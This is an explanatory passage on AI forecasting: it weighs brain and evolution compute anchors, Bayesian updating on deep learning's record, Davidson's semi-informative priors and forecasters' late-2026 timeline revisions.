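Some researchers have tried to turn the evolutionary argument into numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts. The main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and a signal crosses each of them roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each one gives

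$$10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed.

These figures estimate how much is enough, and the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many will do, but a better design might need fewer. Another method, scaling up from the retina, gives anything from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ depending on which model of the retina is right, so the central figure is only a rough estimate.

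Running a brain is also much cheaper than producing one. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two of Cotra's estimates come straight from biology. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, uses $10^{24}$ FLOP. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and by the computation in a typical nervous system, which is about that of a tiny worm:

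$$10^{16}\ \text{s}\times 10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra treated evolution's computation as a rough upper limit on the compute needed, and gave about a 90% chance that this much or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Much of that computation was wasteful from an engineer's point of view, because natural selection also favors traits such as strong immune systems, and a clever animal can die young by accident.

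### How much could luck add?

If Earth was lucky, repeating evolution once might not be enough, so the $10^{41}$ estimate may be too low. The researcher Ege Erdil, in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, shows that the correction may be much smaller than multiplying by the number of planets that failed for each one that succeeded, because one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones with the same total time. With $N$ hard steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of success, but doubling the time multiplies it by $2^N$.

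Erdil takes the odds from Hanson's model of civilisations that spread through space, in which roughly one planet in $10^{20}$ produces such a civilisation. To raise the chance to about even, evolution would have to run about $10^{20/N}$ times as long, where $N$ is the number of hard steps (separate lucky events) required. This factor shrinks as the number of steps grows, from $10^{20}$ with one step to ten billion with two and 100 with ten.

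*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of criticisms of Cotra's figure, puts the correction between nothing and a factor of a million. No correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, which is too short a time for hard steps. But this depends heavily on Hanson's model. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in $10^{1000}$ and five hard steps, the same formula gives a factor of $10^{200}$.

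Besides luck, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for animals to evolve in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that this could make it too low by many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that simulating a billion years of a world as detailed as the video game Minecraft would take only about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, which is negligible compared with $10^{41}$. Simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom might take $10^{60}$, but it is hard to see why intelligence would need that much detail.

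The table compares these figures with actual training runs.

| What the compute is for | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | $10^{24}$ |
| Largest AI training runs of 2025 | over $10^{26}$ |
| Cotra's median if a human lifetime is the best guide | $10^{27}$ |
| Largest training runs of 2030, as Epoch AI projects | about $10^{29}$ |
| Cotra's medians from scaling up the networks of 2020 | $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ |
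| All animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ |
| The same, with Ahuja and Schmidt's largest correction for luck | $10^{47}$ |

Training runs have already used at least a hundred times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, without producing a machine that can do everything a person can. As with the gap in training data, the likely reasons are that children learn more efficiently and that evolution has already built into their brains some of what a model has to learn in training.

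Deep learning compares better with evolution. At Cotra's rate of $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run equals about ten seconds of evolution. Cotra made a similar point in 2020 about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which had used less computation than one second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Even allowing for the help that language models get from human text, $10^{41}$ FLOP looks like an extremely loose upper limit.

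### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that comparisons like these are worthless for predicting when AI will arrive. He argues that the compute needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know, and that nobody can use biology to predict how much they will know in 2030. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the argument, progress comes from new kinds of algorithm. No amount of compute would have turned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, into GPT-3.

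Carlsmith's figures give this some support. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform $4\times10^{17}$ operations a second, 400 times the central estimate for a brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. This suggests that hardware was not the only obstacle.

The usual reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that researchers find better algorithms soon after they have enough compute to test them. The transformer fits this fairly well, since its advantage over older networks grows with scale. The objection is also weaker against an upper limit on the compute needed than against a predicted date. Someone can learn from evolution that some amount of compute is enough without claiming that engineers will need that much, or knowing when they will succeed with less.

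Cotra's dates were off partly because she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, according to a later check described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That growth depends on money, chips and methods, so the error would have thrown off the forecast even if its biological assumptions had been perfect.

### What deep learning adds

Shulman's slides separate evidence about how good people are at solving AI problems from evidence about how hard those problems are. Evolution was the main evidence about difficulty, but progress in AI is also evidence about it and has an advantage over evolution.

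People's existence guarantees that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, but not that their engineers will reproduce it. If workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one only by a freak accident, on one planet in a million, that planet's inhabitants should expect something like centuries of building machines that never get beyond arithmetic. Deep learning's success since 2012 is therefore more like sonar than like human intelligence, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not it had happened.

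The copying objection applies here too, because the text that language models learn from is a product of the lucky accident. The models could succeed by copying from that text even if intelligence were almost impossible to evolve. That would be a serious problem for estimating how many planets have civilisations, but it matters much less for reproducing intelligence on Earth, where the text already exists.

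A different selection effect may also apply. Researchers tried many approaches to AI, and people now ask what deep learning implies because it is the one that worked. The chance that at least one approach would succeed was higher than the chance that any particular one would. But researchers have tried perhaps dozens of broad approaches, not $10^{20}$, so this effect can't account for much luck.

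In 2022, a commenter in Erdil's discussion thought deep learning's success made the evolution estimate wildly improbable as a guide to how much compute AI would need. Erdil replied that a decade of progress, during which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude, was not strong evidence against a requirement of around $10^{40}$ FLOP. That is right if the last part of intelligence is vastly harder to produce than the rest, because we could then infer little about the total compute needed from success at the earlier parts.

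However, deep learning provides evidence about some of the steps where convergent evolution can't rule out luck. Shulman and Bostrom worried that neurons might contain some hidden, extraordinary feat of design. Artificial neurons are far simpler, yet networks of them have learned to see, talk and prove theorems, so those abilities don't require any such feat. Language and mathematics are also among the abilities that separate people from crows. Evolution provides only one example of that step, and the selection effect is most severe there.

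By contrast, evolution produced some abilities that AI still does badly, such as learning from little experience and handling objects in a messy world, in several separate branches of animals. These abilities therefore probably do not need extraordinary luck to evolve once an animal has a nervous system, although engineers may still take a long time to find out how they work. Combining them with language and mathematics could be harder than producing either set alone, and so far only humans have both.

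## How far should the record change an estimate of the difficulty?

How far deep learning's record should move someone's estimate of the difficulty depends on what they believed beforehand and on how strongly each view led them to expect what happened. Bayes' rule combines the two. For competing views $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and a record $R$,

$$P(H_i\mid R)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(R\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(R\mid H_j)}$$

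Here $P(H_i)$ is the prior, the probability someone gave view $H_i$ before seeing the record, and $P(R\mid H_i)$ is the probability of the record if that view is right. The denominator adds up the product of these two for every view, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose someone in 2012 is weighing three views of what it takes to build a machine that can do people's intellectual work. In the table below, the priors and the chances of the record under each view are only illustrative, and the other two columns follow from them.

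| View | Prior in 2012 | Chance of the record if true | Product | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a few general methods suffice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.52 |
| B: it takes many separate insights | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| C: general methods go far, then stall on a hidden difficulty | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.192, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column.

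The many-insights view gets only 0.02 because, if each kind of thinking needed its own discovery, it would be very surprising for one training loop to handle pictures, conversation and proofs within fourteen years. The few-methods view gets 0.5 rather than close to 1 because researchers might not have found the right methods by now, or might not have had the money for enough compute. The stall view gets nearly as much because anyone who holds it also expects general methods to do well for a long time. Only the ratios between these three numbers matter, so halving all of them would leave the results unchanged.

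The probability of the many-insights view falls from 60% to 6%, but the odds of the few-methods view against the stall view rise only from 1:1 to 5:4. Something hard remains on both the many-insights and stall views, and their combined probability falls from 80% to 48%. So the record can be very strong evidence that intelligence isn't a long list of separate problems and still leave the chance of a serious problem ahead close to 50%.

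The result depends heavily on the 0.02. Raising it to 0.1 gives probabilities of 42% for few methods, 25% for many insights and 33% for a stall. At 0.2, the many-insights view is again the most probable, at 40%.

Some evidence supports a low number. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so people who expected slow progress did give very low odds to parts of what happened. But they may have expected slow progress for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Someone who thinks the leading companies have made dozens of important discoveries without publishing them could reasonably choose 0.1 or more, because in that case the many insights were needed and people found them.

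The stall view also benefits from hindsight. Hardly anyone in 2012 would have stated it in the form it has here. People worked out its details after seeing what deep learning could and couldn't do, so it fits the record partly because they shaped it to fit. This is a reason to give it somewhat less credit than it gets in the table.

### Evidence that would separate few methods from a stall

The few-methods and stall views mostly agree about the past, so a good test has to involve something today's models can't do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests two tests: how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, and how fast a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The relativity test is harder than the version with text from before 1900, because the model would also lack Maxwell's equations and the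 geometry of curved space, so we would learn even less from a failure.

The game test is more practical. Models have already mastered the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but a commercial game can last for dozens of hours and require the player to remember what happened in the first hour. Suppose, again just for illustration, that models have an 80% chance of passing such a test by the end of 2027 if a few methods suffice, and a 30% chance if there is a hidden difficulty. Starting from odds of 5 to 4 in favour of few methods, a pass would raise them to about 3.3 to 1, while a failure would shift them to 2.8 to 1 in favour of a hidden difficulty.

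Those numbers are right only if people who expect a stall also expect models to fail. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI will soon surpass human experts at everything. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he predicts that models will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by next year. A pass would give someone with his view hardly any reason to change it, because they already expected it.

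A pattern that held over several generations of models would be better evidence than any single test. The clearest sign of a hidden difficulty would be a weakness, such as poor learning on the job, that persisted while scores on other tasks kept rising, even after companies spent heavily to fix it.

### Running the calculation backwards

Someone can also apply Bayes' rule in reverse, starting from what they believe now and removing the effect of the record to find what they must have believed in 2012. If no sensible person would have held that earlier belief, something is wrong with the current one.

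Someone who accepts the chances in the table and still gives the many-insights view 60% today, with the rest split evenly between few methods and a stall, must have been 97% sure of many insights before deep learning's rise. Dividing each of today's probabilities by the matching chance gives 30 for many insights, 0.4 for few methods and 0.5 for a stall, and 30 is 97% of the total. Very few people had grounds for such confidence. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that what people knew about brains and AI was compatible with either few algorithms or many.

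The same check can also reveal overconfidence in the other direction. Someone who is now 99% sure that a few methods suffice, and splits the remaining 1% evenly between the other views, must have been 88% sure in 2012 and given a hidden difficulty less than a 1% chance. The record alone can't justify that much confidence, because it provides little evidence for distinguishing a hidden difficulty from the view that a few methods suffice.

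Many people never tracked their estimates over time. They started thinking about the question after some surprising result and settled on a number that didn't sound too wild. That number may be fine, but it may also leave out most of the evidence, because the result had already changed what sounded wild to them. Some people may say that nothing since 2012 surprised them. If that is true, they understand the field unusually well and should be able to make fairly detailed predictions about the next few years, which others can check.

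### A prior built from years, people and compute

The example assumed its priors. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to derive a prior from very little information. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Each year they learn how many people are working on AI, how much compute they use, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money.

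The simplest answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

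After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036. But the rule has absurd consequences. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule would have required researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop to give AGI a 50% chance in the field's first year and 91% within ten.

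Starting with no opinion is hard because there are several ways to do it, and they give different estimates. For example, someone who treats every date in the next billion years as equally likely would give AGI a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and no realistic amount of evidence would raise that to a sensible figure.

Davidson addresses this by basing the chance of success in the first year on other ambitious projects, including technologies that serious fields set out to build and famous conjectures in mathematics. Davidson's range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

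With one virtual success, a first-year chance of $1/X$ and $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

For $X=300$, $n=64$ and $m=16$, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. (Laplace's rule is the same formula with $X=2$.)

Counting each year as one attempt may be wrong, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining an attempt as a percentage increase in total research effort or in the compute used to develop the largest systems.

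| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

After weighing the methods together and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other reasonable settings give 1% to 18% for 2036.

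The most useful result is that decades of failure reduce the estimated chance of AGI only slightly. In the central case, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson applies the earlier backwards check to dates and concludes that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

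This method ignores how much AI can do, so it can't distinguish between few methods, many insights and a stall. According to Epoch AI, Davidson considered this one of the method's main weaknesses and thought it made the near-term chances too high, because the systems of the time fell so far short of AGI. Including that evidence now would raise the estimate instead. If someone thinks the record since 2021 is ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by then becomes 47%. The factor of ten is a guess, used to illustrate how evidence can change a figure that Davidson meant as a starting point.

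### How forecasters read the evidence of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

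Their main reason is METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's own models.

This is a good way to learn from evidence, since the group published its expectations before the result came in. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which is much less remarkable. A measurement that looks very improbable under someone's model is also more likely than usual to be wrong.

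The speed-up mostly suggests that AI will shorten the search for whatever is still missing. It isn't direct evidence that a few methods suffice. Someone who expects a hidden difficulty could accept both METR's figure and the forecast for 2027, and still expect the automated researchers to face a hard problem.

Patel (2026) takes a similar position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where models went from doing sums unreliably in 2023 to solving a million-dollar problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as settle conjectures, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe gives a better model,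 which it can measure.

Patel also argues that deep learning has needed little new theory. One researcher, Sholto Douglas, told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already had attention and knew what it was good for. If that is typical, many of the field's advances come from persistently combining known pieces, which models are very good at. This counts against the many-insights view, or at least the idea that the insights have to be deep.

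The record is much weaker evidence against a stall. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a million-dollar problem without that ability. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought proofs required the ability, but other work may still depend on it. Patel himself says that models are still worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. He thinks today's methods are missing something that AI researchers will find within a few years.

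Whether researchers can supply the missing part may depend on whether they can measure progress towards it. One critic, Cindy Wu, argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that earlier improvements spread well beyond the tests they were made for. Researchers built the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and both proved useful almost everywhere. This is decent evidence about the kinds of improvement researchers have already found, but weaker evidence about a hidden difficulty, since an ability that no current test measures could stay missing while every score goes up.

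Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the probability above 50%, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once AI does the research. Erdil's position is consistent with a few methods being enough, as long as they need much more compute and data than companies have now.

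Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than their dates suggest. Evidence four times as probable on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). They disagree about what research can achieve on fixed resources, so the best evidence would come from measuring that directly, for example by training models with new methods on old budgets, as Davidson proposes.

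Other researchers expect something closer to a stall. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. If he is right, even automating every task won't produce a sudden jump, and the hidden difficulty is in the work that remains.

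In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that progress has been rapid and doesn't assume that people have a mysterious ability that machines could never copy. His first argument, about priors, is that predicting the largest and fastest change in human history within the next few years is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. But he concedes that the forecasting record mostly favours the enthusiasts over their critics, and that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive.

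A low prior for a sudden transformation doesn't imply a low prior for the few-methods view, though. Intelligence could need only a few ideas and still change the world slowly because chips are expensive, factories take time to build, or people are reluctant to reorganise their work. Williams's scepticism is about speed and scale, so someone can share all of it and still think the record shows that intelligence is easier to reproduce than they used to believe.

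### One trend counted several times

One piece of evidence can easily look like several. Lifland and colleagues compare several ways of predicting when AI systems will overtake people at research, and the table lists five of them.

| Method | Based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the help people get from AI | People's own reports | Mid-2028 |
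| Growth in the share of tasks AI automates | Anthropic's figures | Late 2027 |
| Growing speed-up per point on Epoch's index | Speed-up now and a year ago | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five results agree fairly well, but they aren't all independent. At least three depend on how fast Anthropic is moving or on what it has automated. If Anthropic turned out to be unusual, or METR's estimate too high, several of the dates would shift together.

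The same can happen over time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, and added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Adding them was sensible, but the three measures overlap because revenue and speed-ups also rise when models get better at long programming tasks.

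The way to avoid double counting is to ask how surprising each result is given the earlier ones:

$$P(R_1,R_2\mid H)=P(R_1\mid H)\times P(R_2\mid R_1,H)$$

Suppose someone who holds the many-insights view gave September's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations a 2% chance, and someone who holds the few-methods view gave it 50%. The proof then favors the few-methods view by a likelihood ratio of 25. Once a model had solved one famous problem, everyone had reason to expect more. If the many-insights view then gave November's proof about the Riemann hypothesis a 50% chance and the few-methods view gave it 70%, the second proof multiplies the ratio by only 1.4, for a total of 35. Treating the second proof as equally surprising would instead give 25 × 25, or 625.

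A result should change the estimate more if it comes in an area unlike those of earlier results. Robots that learned to do unfamiliar housework reliably would be stronger evidence than another famous proof, because past success in mathematics gives us much less reason to expect such robots than to expect another proof.

### Why a date isn't a measure of difficulty

Most forecasts are about when AI will reach some level, which depends on both how difficult that level is to reach and how fast companies and researchers supply the resources it requires. An early date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence is easy to reproduce, though people often read it that way. If spending levelled off and growth in training compute slowed from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, any given increase in compute would take about five times as long, but the difficulty would be the same.

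The compute version of Davidson's method has the same property. If each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run counts as one attempt, fourfold annual growth gives about 139 attempts a year, and 1.3-fold growth gives about 26. A fall in investment would therefore push the predicted date back even if nobody had learned that intelligence is harder to reproduce. An international agreement to slow down would have the same effect, which is why Lifland and colleagues include the condition that there is no deliberate slowdown.

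Automated research can further weaken the link between when people expect AGI and how hard they think intelligence is to reproduce. Suppose fifty insights are missing and people find one every two years. The work would take a century, or five years if AI made the search twenty times as fast. Someone who believes this could forecast AGI in 2031 while thinking that intelligence requires many more ideas than most people assume. Another forecaster could think the problem is simpler, with only one idea missing, but forecast a later date because they expect people to take until 2045 to find it.
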